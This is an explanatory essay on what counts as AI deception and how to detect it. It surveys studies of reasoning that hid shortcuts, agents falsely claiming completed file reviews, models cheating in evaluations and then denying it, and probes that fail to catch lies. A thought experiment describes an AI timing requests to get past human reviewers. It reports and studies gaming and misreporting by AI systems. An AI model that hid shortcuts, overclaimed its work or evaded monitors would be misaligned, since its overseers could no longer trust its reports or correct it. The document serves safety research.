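Part of this experiment has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the researchers repeated the training, the models picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

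They then repeated the general-preferences condition with full stories, a newer model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the original pattern did not return. More than one of the changes therefore seems to have mattered. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short.

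Wen and colleagues replied that leaving out the stories simulated raters who have no time to check a long text, and that they had not intended people to be deceived. That defence is reasonable on the question of intention. But the story model was usually in the same position as Michael at the bridge, and its behaviour shows what training does to a system that cannot do the task and is rewarded for seeming to do it.

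The repeated experiment gives some support to Apollo's side, because the model learned to be right once this was possible and better rewarded. But Chandna and colleagues had improved the reward as well as the model, so capability alone does not explain the result. A task too hard for both the system and its evaluator would recreate the original conditions, however capable the system was.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

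Newer evidence comes from an accident at Google. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

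Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

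Suppose the signs in the solutions give a fair count of the shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. It mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by a quarter.

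In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The case fits the design-error view particularly well. The penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, and Google had not meant to apply it there. On the effect view, the model withheld a signal and gained by doing so, because a grader that learned of the shortcut would have penalised it. This counts as deception if a grader can hold beliefs. Any developer who then trusted the reasoning would be in Ofria's position, relying on a test that the system had learned to pass. On the hidden-failure view, the failure was no longer visible to anyone who read only the reasoning,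 until Google compared the reasoning with the solutions.

These figures don't establish whether the model was deceptive under the intention view. Training could have made certain words rarer without the model representing a reader, or the model could have left them out to avoid being caught. A counterfactual test, such as telling the model that nobody will read or score its reasoning, could help separate these explanations. Cheng reports that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so deliberate omission is at least possible.

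Training can make a model's reasoning misleading even without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks that they could cheat at. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. This probably happened because honest-sounding reasoning was close to what the original model would have written, so it avoided the penalty. The designers had added the penalty for unrelated reasons, and it left them with a false account of what the model was doing.

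### Agents that report work they did not do

The most direct evidence on current systems concerns agents, models that use software over many steps and then tell the user what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. The researchers compared each agent's final report with a record of what it had opened, and counted a whole file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

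Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 reviews. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading.

| Model | Reviews in which it opened every file | Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews |
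|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

Smyth and colleagues found that in both model families, capability had no effect on how often agents that had left files unread gave misleading reports. The overall totals give Apollo's side some support, since Fable 5 misled less often than the weaker Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6-sol less often than GPT-5.6-luna. But this was mainly because the stronger models finished more of their reviews. If this pattern holds, greater capability will eliminate false reports on jobs that agents can easily finish, but false reports will persist on work that is still too long or tedious.

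The false reports also concealed failures to find defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that some defects might have been missed.

The five jobs were demanding, and the researchers designed them partly to bring out this behaviour, so the rates will not apply to all work. But the behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 per cent of the misaligned episodes.

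### Did the agent know?

A false report could be a lie or an error. Smyth and colleagues avoid having to decide which. They say that an agent overclaims if its report contradicts evidence in its context, the text it has in front of it, and they infer nothing about intent. This definition excludes an agent that is merely wrong about the outside world, but meeting it doesn't show that the agent knew its report was false. An agent can have the evidence in its context and still be mistaken about what it shows.

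In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Laksh Advani compares an agent's claim with the state of the software it was working on, and calls a mismatch "false success". This definition would cover even an agent that had no sign its command had failed. On one set of tasks involving personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8 per cent of failures among the kinds of agent that explicitly announce when they have finished.

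Developers have also started to report tests for this behaviour in the system cards they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours, while Anthropic's cards for Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", a term that doesn't specify a motive. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on unchecked claims from subagents, other agents to which it has given part of the work. An agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may be making an honest mistake, even if the subagent intended to mislead.

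Shkolnikov's point about unreliable systems suggests that an agent that simply loses track of its work should sometimes claim to have skipped files it opened. Smyth and colleagues did not look for this mistake, because they put every review in which the agent had opened all the files into one category, whatever it reported. If agents almost never made this mistake, that would suggest their false claims persist because they look like success. This would satisfy the effect view but would not establish intent.

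A test modelled on the tennis umpire's replay could go further. Just before the agent writes its report, the researchers would show it a list of the files it had not opened, without suggesting that anyone else would see the list. An agent that had only forgotten should then report that it did not open those files. If it still claimed a complete review, forgetting could not explain the claim, though a habit of writing confident endings could.

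### Early and easy to fix?

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for the false reports. In one, evaluators during training could not tell finished work from a convincing summary, so they rewarded both. This would be Goodhart deception, and it fits the model of Lang and colleagues. In the other, the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. A system that had learned to do the work and one that had learned to claim it was done would have earned the same rewards, and they would behave differently only when the work took more effort.

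The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the prediction that unintended failures surface early. If that explanation is right, nobody could have seen this failure during training, because no agent had yet made a false claim. The failure would appear only after release, when users gave agents longer jobs. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, and the evidence on difficulty is mixed. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks. But Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents said they had finished after barely exploring.

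Advani found that AI judges reading agents' conversations to check whether they had succeeded often took a confident closing message as evidence of success, and that agents whose work had failed wrote these messages too. A developer looking for deception could therefore use many such judges and still miss the failures. If the developer also used the judges' scores as rewards, training would favour confident closing messages.

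Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of incomplete cases in the file reviews. The training may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to other kinds of work, such as long but feasible tasks.

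The security company Gray Swan tested recent models in 25 scenarios that offered a shortcut, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the shortcut 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 took it 4.1 per cent of the time. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9 and 62.8 per cent. The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, and the wide spread suggests that the reduction depends on how a developer trains its models and doesn't come automatically with progress in the field. These figures cover only shortcuts, though, and a model that rarely takes them could still exaggerate how much of a long job it had finished.

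### What happens when a model notices

It is harder to test whether deception stops or becomes intentional once a system notices it, because researchers need some sign of noticing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK government, has looked for such signs in cybersecurity exercises, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear trend with capability across developers.

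AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

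The written reasoning shows both outcomes that Apollo's author predicted. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and held back, while others considered it and went ahead. A model that goes ahead and later denies it comes close to deceiving on purpose. But in many runs the models cheated without any reasoning about it, so a capable model can apparently break a rule without first considering whether to. Google's accident is a reason for caution here, because a model may notice a shortcut without writing about it.

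Apollo's prediction concerned models with "sufficient" awareness of their situation, so unintended misleading can count against it only if there is an independent measure of how much awareness is sufficient. Without one, a defender of the prediction could always say that the models that misled unintentionally, including these, weren't aware enough.

### Convenient beliefs

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a reason to doubt that understanding what people want will be enough. Baum analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, suppose that breaking the rule adds $g$ to the reward, that the monitor catches a violation with probability $p$, and that getting caught costs $c$. Breaking the rule then pays, on average, whenever

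$$g > pc$$

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 5, violations benefit the agent on average as long as the monitor catches fewer than one in five. More training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers $p$, the probability of being caught, and makes violations more attractive. Baum argues that such training can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. The same agent might still explain the rules correctly if asked.

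Baum also argues that this kind of training can favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a rule does not apply to its task, break the rule and earn more reward. Training would then reinforce the reasoning together with the action. This would be O'Gara's convenient belief on a small scale. If later asked whether it had followed the rules, the agent would sincerely say yes, like the trading system that forgot its fraud. The models that told AISI their banned actions were allowed could be examples, but they could equally have misread the rules from the start or been making excuses.

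Greater capability would not obviously help with this, since a more capable system can also build a better argument for the convenient conclusion. But Baum is analyzing incentives, and no experiment discussed here shows training giving a capable model a sincere false belief. Such an experiment would be difficult because researchers would have to establish what the model believed without relying on its own reports. O'Gara's larger scenario, in which models are honestly convinced that they should have power, is even further from anything researchers have observed. Researchers also have no evidence on the opposing claim that unintended deception is unlikely to end in catastrophe.

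Researchers have begun to measure the selection itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for calculating how much different training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The method could show whether a particular reward was making false claims of finished work more frequent, but not whether the model believed those claims. If the reward was responsible, a developer could change it before release.

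## What each view implies for detecting deceptive AI

Many safety researchers want to examine the trained model as well as its reward. To do this they would use a *deception detector*, a method that flags when a system is being deceptive, often by reading its internal states. The definition of deception determines what the detector should flag and what a developer can conclude when it flags nothing.

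### A target for each view

Someone who holds the effect view has to compare observers' beliefs with the facts. For the robot hand, they would ask evaluators whether the hand is holding the ball in each clip, then check the ball from another angle. Smyth and colleagues did something similar when they compared agents' reports with a log of the files the agents had opened.

This comparison catches false beliefs whatever goes on inside the system, including those that a sincere but mistaken system spreads. But it works only if someone can find out the facts, and only after somebody has been misled. The robot in the grid, which was waiting for training to end, would pass. A false alarm usually wastes only the time spent looking into an honest mistake or a harmless simplification. It does more harm if the developer responds by penalising every answer that gives some reader a wrong idea, since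 the model may then bury its answers in caveats.

On the intention view, the detector has to find an aim to mislead inside the system. It could in principle catch a plan to deceive before anyone was misled. It would miss the robot hand, Ofria's organisms and the trading system that had no memory of its fraud, because none of them had such an aim. False alarms are a serious problem because the responses are drastic. Smith and colleagues mention investigating the model more deeply or pausing its deployment.

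Engineers who search a network for concealment may find some that is worth keeping. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware when regulators inspect it, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care instead. A detector might flag all three, but the first is the only one that engineers clearly should remove.

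On the design-error view, the designer should audit the measure by listing the outcomes that matter, looking for pairs that evaluators could not tell apart, and asking which outcome in each pair is easier to reach. This could have exposed the problem with the robot hand's single camera before training began. But an audit misses systems that score well in order to pursue a different goal, as well as gaps in the measure that nobody thinks of. Ofria closed the gap he knew about, but his organisms exploited another. A false alarm might lead the designer to buy an unnecessary camera.

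### Failures that wait for a trigger

Stephen Casper's *EIS VIII* (2023), a post subtitled "An Engineer's Understanding of Deceptive Alignment", is the best-known statement of the hidden-failure view. Casper accepts that the 2019 definition of deceptive alignment is useful to people developing a system, because each of its conditions suggests something to avoid. The definition is less useful to an engineer debugging a finished system, who faces a model that will misbehave on some input that is hard to find during development. Why the model misbehaves matters less to that engineer.

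Casper takes an extreme example from Paul Christiano, in which a system behaves well until it sees the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem. Its developers cannot produce the solution, so none of their tests will trigger the bad behavior.

Casper compares such failures to *trojans*, weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model so that a particular trigger causes unexpected behaviour. Researchers already have methods for finding and removing trojans, and Casper thinks work on deception should build on them. The network will probably also contain a good deal of circuitry devoted to the betrayal. Engineers who cannot produce the trigger might still activate that circuitry by altering the network's internal state directly, which Casper likens to giving the model hallucinations.

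Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that much of this work would not carry over. Finding a trojan's trigger is useful when you know what the bad behaviour looks like, but with deception, working out what it looks like is part of the problem. Some methods look for unusual statistics left by the planted behaviour, whereas deception would come from the model's normal reasoning. A deceptive system might also have no trigger. It could care about people's impressions of it and be helpful or harmful depending on which worked best, without ever changing suddenly. Conversely, a system might change its behaviour abruptly because it had detected an asteroid heading for Earth, and nobody would want to call that deceptive.

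Casper agreed with most of this and added the point about gradual failures to the post. Casper replied that the asteroid case does not fit the definition, because the definition covers only behaviour people do not want. Steiner also doubted that engineers should repair a deceptive model by removing whatever caused its change in behaviour, since other faults would probably remain. Steiner would rather find out why training had produced the deception and train a new model.

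The robot hand does not fit Casper's version of the view well, because it had no rare trigger and only appeared to grasp the object in front of evaluators throughout training. Evaluators missed the failure because they could not see it from the camera's position. Testing the hand on more unusual inputs would have helped only if one of the tests had happened to change the camera angle.

| | Effect view | Intention view | Design-error view | Hidden-failure view |
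|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for | False beliefs that benefit the system | An aim to mislead, inside the system | Outcomes that evaluators cannot tell apart | Bad behaviour that ordinary tests do not bring out |
| What it catches | Misleading behaviour, sincere or not | Plans, including failed ones and future ones | Tricks that the reward favours, even before training | Trojans and delayed betrayals |
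| What it misses | Plans not yet carried out, and facts nobody can check | Misleading that nothing in the system aims at | Systems that score well to protect their own goals, and gaps nobody thought of | Gradual failures, and failures that testers see but misread |
| Cost of a false alarm | Time spent on honest mistakes and simplifications | A harmless system delayed or retrained | An unnecessary check or camera | The loss of a useful response to a rare event |
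| The robot hand | Caught if someone checks the ball from another angle | Not caught | Caught if someone asks what one camera cannot show | Caught only if a test changes the view |

### How a probe works

Most work on detecting deception inside a model uses *probes*. As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. If $h$ is the list of activations, a typical probe computes

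$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. Researchers choose both by fitting the formula to examples already labelled honest or deceptive. They need a second set of labelled examples to test the probe, and a third to decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for training deception probes, which Apollo Research's probe also uses. Researchers give a model the start of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They leave out the last few tokens so the probe cannot learn from whether the finished statement is true. The only systematic difference is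 then the instruction, and researchers hope that the probe will learn to recognize an intention to deceive.

Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change how many deceptive responses it catches. The creators of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2 per cent. If a developer ran the corrected probe on 100,000 answers, of which 100 were deceptive, it would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

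### When the label may be wrong

Smith and colleagues argue that the shortage of reliable labels is the main obstacle to progress, because labeling behavior as strategic deception means making a claim about what a model believes and wants. Reflexive behavior can look the same as planned behavior, and roleplay and changes of belief also make labeling harder.

Models trained to be helpful and honest seldom deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers often test them in stories. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay truthful when they have an incentive to lie, includes a story in which the model guards a secret facility under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by writing a scene, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK would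 label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been playing a role, like an actor who says false things on stage without trying to fool the audience.

Smith and colleagues looked for signs that models treat such prompts as fiction. They asked several models whether these prompts were likely to come up in real use, and the newer and larger models generally rated most of them implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed "AI safety researcher" when asked what job the prompt's author probably had. The questions may have prompted this suspicion, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, but the stage directions appeared before anyone asked the questions.

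In a contrasting experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this claim, whereas in the MASK stories it nearly always went back to being Gemini when told it could stop roleplaying. It was also less persistent when told to "pretend" to be Qwen. The system prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere, even though a researcher might label it a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name.

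Two studies from 2026 examined models' internal representations for such changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on basic questions with known answers, then tracked its scores over the course of a conversation. When the conversation was about whether the model was conscious, answers that the probe scored as factual at the start were scored as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Scores for general scientific facts stayed roughly the same. Replaying a script that the model had not written had a similar effect.

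Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and scored claims that these people would have believed but that are now known to be false. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Further training on a character's answers moved these claims up by only 0.05 in the larger model, and the model defended them under challenge 14 per cent of the time. A deeper form of character training moved them up by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time. So a model can play a part with little change in what it represents as true, but some conversations and some kinds of training do change it, and researchers have to check each case.

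### Looking for lies

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the shortage of labels, and conclude that all of them help but none is enough.

One approach is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its goal in making them. Lies are easier to produce in a laboratory than strategic deception. A system can also mislead people with true statements, but an investigator could ask it follow-up questions and test those answers for lies. However, lying also depends on belief. A model trained to give wrong answers when it sees a trigger may have no belief about whether those answers are true, an author of fiction says false things without lying, and the model that calls itself Qwen may believe that it is Qwen. A lie detector would also miss a system in the position of Michael at the bridge, who didn't know whether what he said was true.

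In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) decide by convention whether roleplay counts as lying. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round is lying, even if it fools nobody. The convention gives clear labels, but the reason for it, that a user would see the same false content, concerns effects on users more than intent.

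They then tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer as more honest than a false one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe nearly always ranks the false answer as more honest.

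| Probe | True answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | Both answers placed after the character's instructions | False answer follows a formatting instruction, true one breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's question about being a helpful AI | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
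| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first test, a probe could score well by recognising the character's instructions. The second test removed that cue, and several probes did worse than guessing. The last test suggests that the probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. For example, a model might be asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the probe must compare "(13)" with "[11]". Most probes rated the wrong answer as more honest because it followed the instruction. In their training examples, honest answers had usually followed instructions too.

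The new probe did better because its training examples included instructions to answer incorrectly, so the obedient answer was not always the true one. It may still depend on another coincidence that nobody has tested for. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed every test for the coincidences that von Klinski and colleagues had identified, but still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

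### Labels from reasoning and from training

Researchers can also take their labels from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is seldom in doubt. But researchers will then label as honest every deception that the model doesn't write about, so they can't tell whether a detector has learned to spot deception or only written mentions of it. Smith and colleagues also expect that future models may plan without writing it down. Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon showed that training can stop a model from mentioning shortcuts while it continues to take them.

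Another approach is to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Researchers might instill the belief by training the model on documents from an invented world where it is true. But they then have to find out whether the model holds the belief, which is no easier than finding out what any other model believes. They can't just ask the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief.

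Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute combined these two approaches. They surveyed seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 models of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a diary entry into French, it reasons that it should use the feminine forms, and does. When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and says it has no information. This is better evidence than a false answer alone, because the belief guides the model's behaviour in a task where nobody mentions the user's gender.

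They tried several detectors on these models and on ordinary models they had instructed to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

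An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did much better on the trained models, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave the judge an advantage. They describe this as circular, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to show that a model believes what it denies. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already detect in some way.

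They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector adds something useful to an audit, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The *strong hope* is that it can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with a probability of at least 95 per cent". They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is far out of reach with current methods.

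### Evidence from the wild, and the hope of generalisation

Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents doing real work, but a misleading report in that setting could have many explanations. For example, the agent may have learned to write what an automatic grader scores highly. Current models may not strategically deceive anyone in ordinary work.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents under pressure and bases its labels on what the agents did. It trains separate probes for falsifying a report, concealing something and equivocating. A probe trained on these labels could be useful to someone who holds the effect view, because the labels can show that a report was misleading, though they don't show why the agent wrote it.

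The remaining option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this has worked without some confirmed serious cases, and that a developer would need that evidence before halting a release because of a probe. They do not predict that the approach will fail.

Research from 2026 gives this hope mixed support. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one family of models detected deception in two other families that were not used to build it, and worked across languages. The researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying prompts, so the probe could not rely on length. This is evidence that lies told on instruction have something in common inside different models.

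Spontaneous lies may be harder to detect than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on a larger one, where 1 is perfect. Those scores combined instructed and spontaneous deception. When the researchers separated the two, the detector distinguished instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but could barely do so for spontaneous deception.

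Natarajan and colleagues found that even instructed deception varies a good deal. They trained probes with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten sets of examples. The standard probe averaged 0.69 and the best single alternative 0.72, but choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.80. On one part of MASK, the standard probe scored 0.37, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.70. The researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper limit, though their tests on artificial data suggest it may be reachable when the type of deception is known in advance. They advise organisations to decide which threat they are worried about and match the probe to it.

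That advice means choosing a definition of deception before building a detector. A company worried that a model will hide its abilities from inspectors needs a different probe from a company worried about flattery, and neither should expect its probe to detect a case like the robot hand in front of a ball.

### From intentions to mechanisms

Even perfect labels would not guarantee that a probe could work, because a probe reads the numbers a model computes with, and these may not match the beliefs and wants that people use to describe the model. For refusal, they sometimes do match. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so an engineer can read a decision to refuse more or less directly from the activations. An aim to deceive, however, might be spread over several mechanisms, or might not correspond to any particular part of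 the network.

A model's deceptions might form a pattern that people can recognise, yet have no shared cause for a probe to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves, for example, may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect them. But as Smith and colleagues explain, the program need not contain anything that represents a discovered attack, because the search can produce each one separately.

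They also imagine a more extreme case, a model that is only an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers would mislead people, and an observer might call the pattern strategic. But a classifier based on how the table was stored could not distinguish the lies from the other answers. No real model could be such a table, since it would need an impossible amount of memory. The example shows only that behaviour can look deceptive without leaving a trace inside the model.

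One reply to these worries, which seems right, is that engineers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how intentions relate to mechanisms. They found the refusal direction without such a theory, and a detector that catches some lies is better than none. This fits the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe. A detector like this gives developers reason to take its alarms seriously, but much less reason to rely on the absence of an alarm, because that requires knowing which kinds of deception it would miss.

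### When deceiving people would work

Some safety researchers see a deeper problem with searching a system's thoughts for deception. In their view, a capable system deceives people because doing so would help it reach its goal. That is a fact about the world, and the system can discover and use it without any individual thought being deceptive.

In one thought experiment, an AI designs biology experiments for people to carry out. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought about getting past human review. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because reviewers have to read the instructions, but whenever the AI starts to consider the reason, the thought breaks off. Another part of the system, which handles stuck problems, translates the situation into an abstract network, as it would a traffic-routing puzzle, and searches for the quickest path.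 The answer is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday, when reviewers happen to be less careful. The plan gets around the reviewers, but each step used an ordinary problem-solving method, so a detector trained on deceptive thoughts might have found nothing to flag.

A system could perhaps avoid this by checking every finished plan for deception, including any plan to get around the check. It could also treat a misled person as a bad outcome and avoid it through ordinary planning, as it would avoid damaging equipment. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they require the system to recognise deception in unfamiliar forms, which is what failed in the story. The story is invented, and no experiment discussed here shows a model doing anything so elaborate.

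If the argument is right, one remedy is to ensure that deceiving people no longer helps the system. The engineer would then need to look again at the reward and at what reviewers can see, which is where someone who holds the design-error view would have started.

### What a silent detector leaves open

Suppose researchers solved all of these problems and built a perfect detector of intentions to deceive. If OpenAI had run it on the robot hand, it would presumably, and correctly, have raised no alarm, but the evaluators would still have believed that the hand was holding the ball.

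An invented example shows how little the designer might learn. Evaluators have approved 100 robot policies. Seventy of these really grasp the ball, 25 stage the grasp because training rewarded the pose, and five stage it in order to fool the evaluators. Let $w$, $e$ and $s$ be the shares of these three groups, and let $d$ be the share of intentional deceivers that the detector catches. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a policy works when there has been no alarm is

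$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{w}{w + e + (1-d)s}$$

Without a detector, the chance is 70 per cent. With a perfect one, $d$ is 1 and the chance rises to 70 in 95, or about 74 per cent. Better detection can remove only the five deceivers, leaving the 25 policies produced by the designer's error. A second camera could remove all 30. If there were 25 intentional deceivers and five accidental ones, the perfect detector would raise the chance to about 93 per cent. How much the designer can conclude when the detector flags nothing therefore depends on how common unintended misleading is, which the detector does not measure.

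There might still have been something useful to find inside the hand's policy. To place the hand between the camera and the ball, the policy may well have tracked the positions of both. A probe trained to read the ball's position could then have revealed that the hand was not holding it. This is a good reason to look inside systems, but such a probe would read what the system represents about the world, and the designer would first have to suspect that the ball's position was worth checking, which a designer who trusted the evaluators' approval would have had no reason to do.

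In other cases, such as the trading system that forgot its fraud, even that information would be missing. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They conclude that developers should also look for the unwanted goals directly.

The same limit applies to agents in ordinary use. If an agent reports that it has read every file and a reliable lie detector raises no alarm, the agent was probably not lying. But it may still have lost track of what it had read, so the developer has to check the log.
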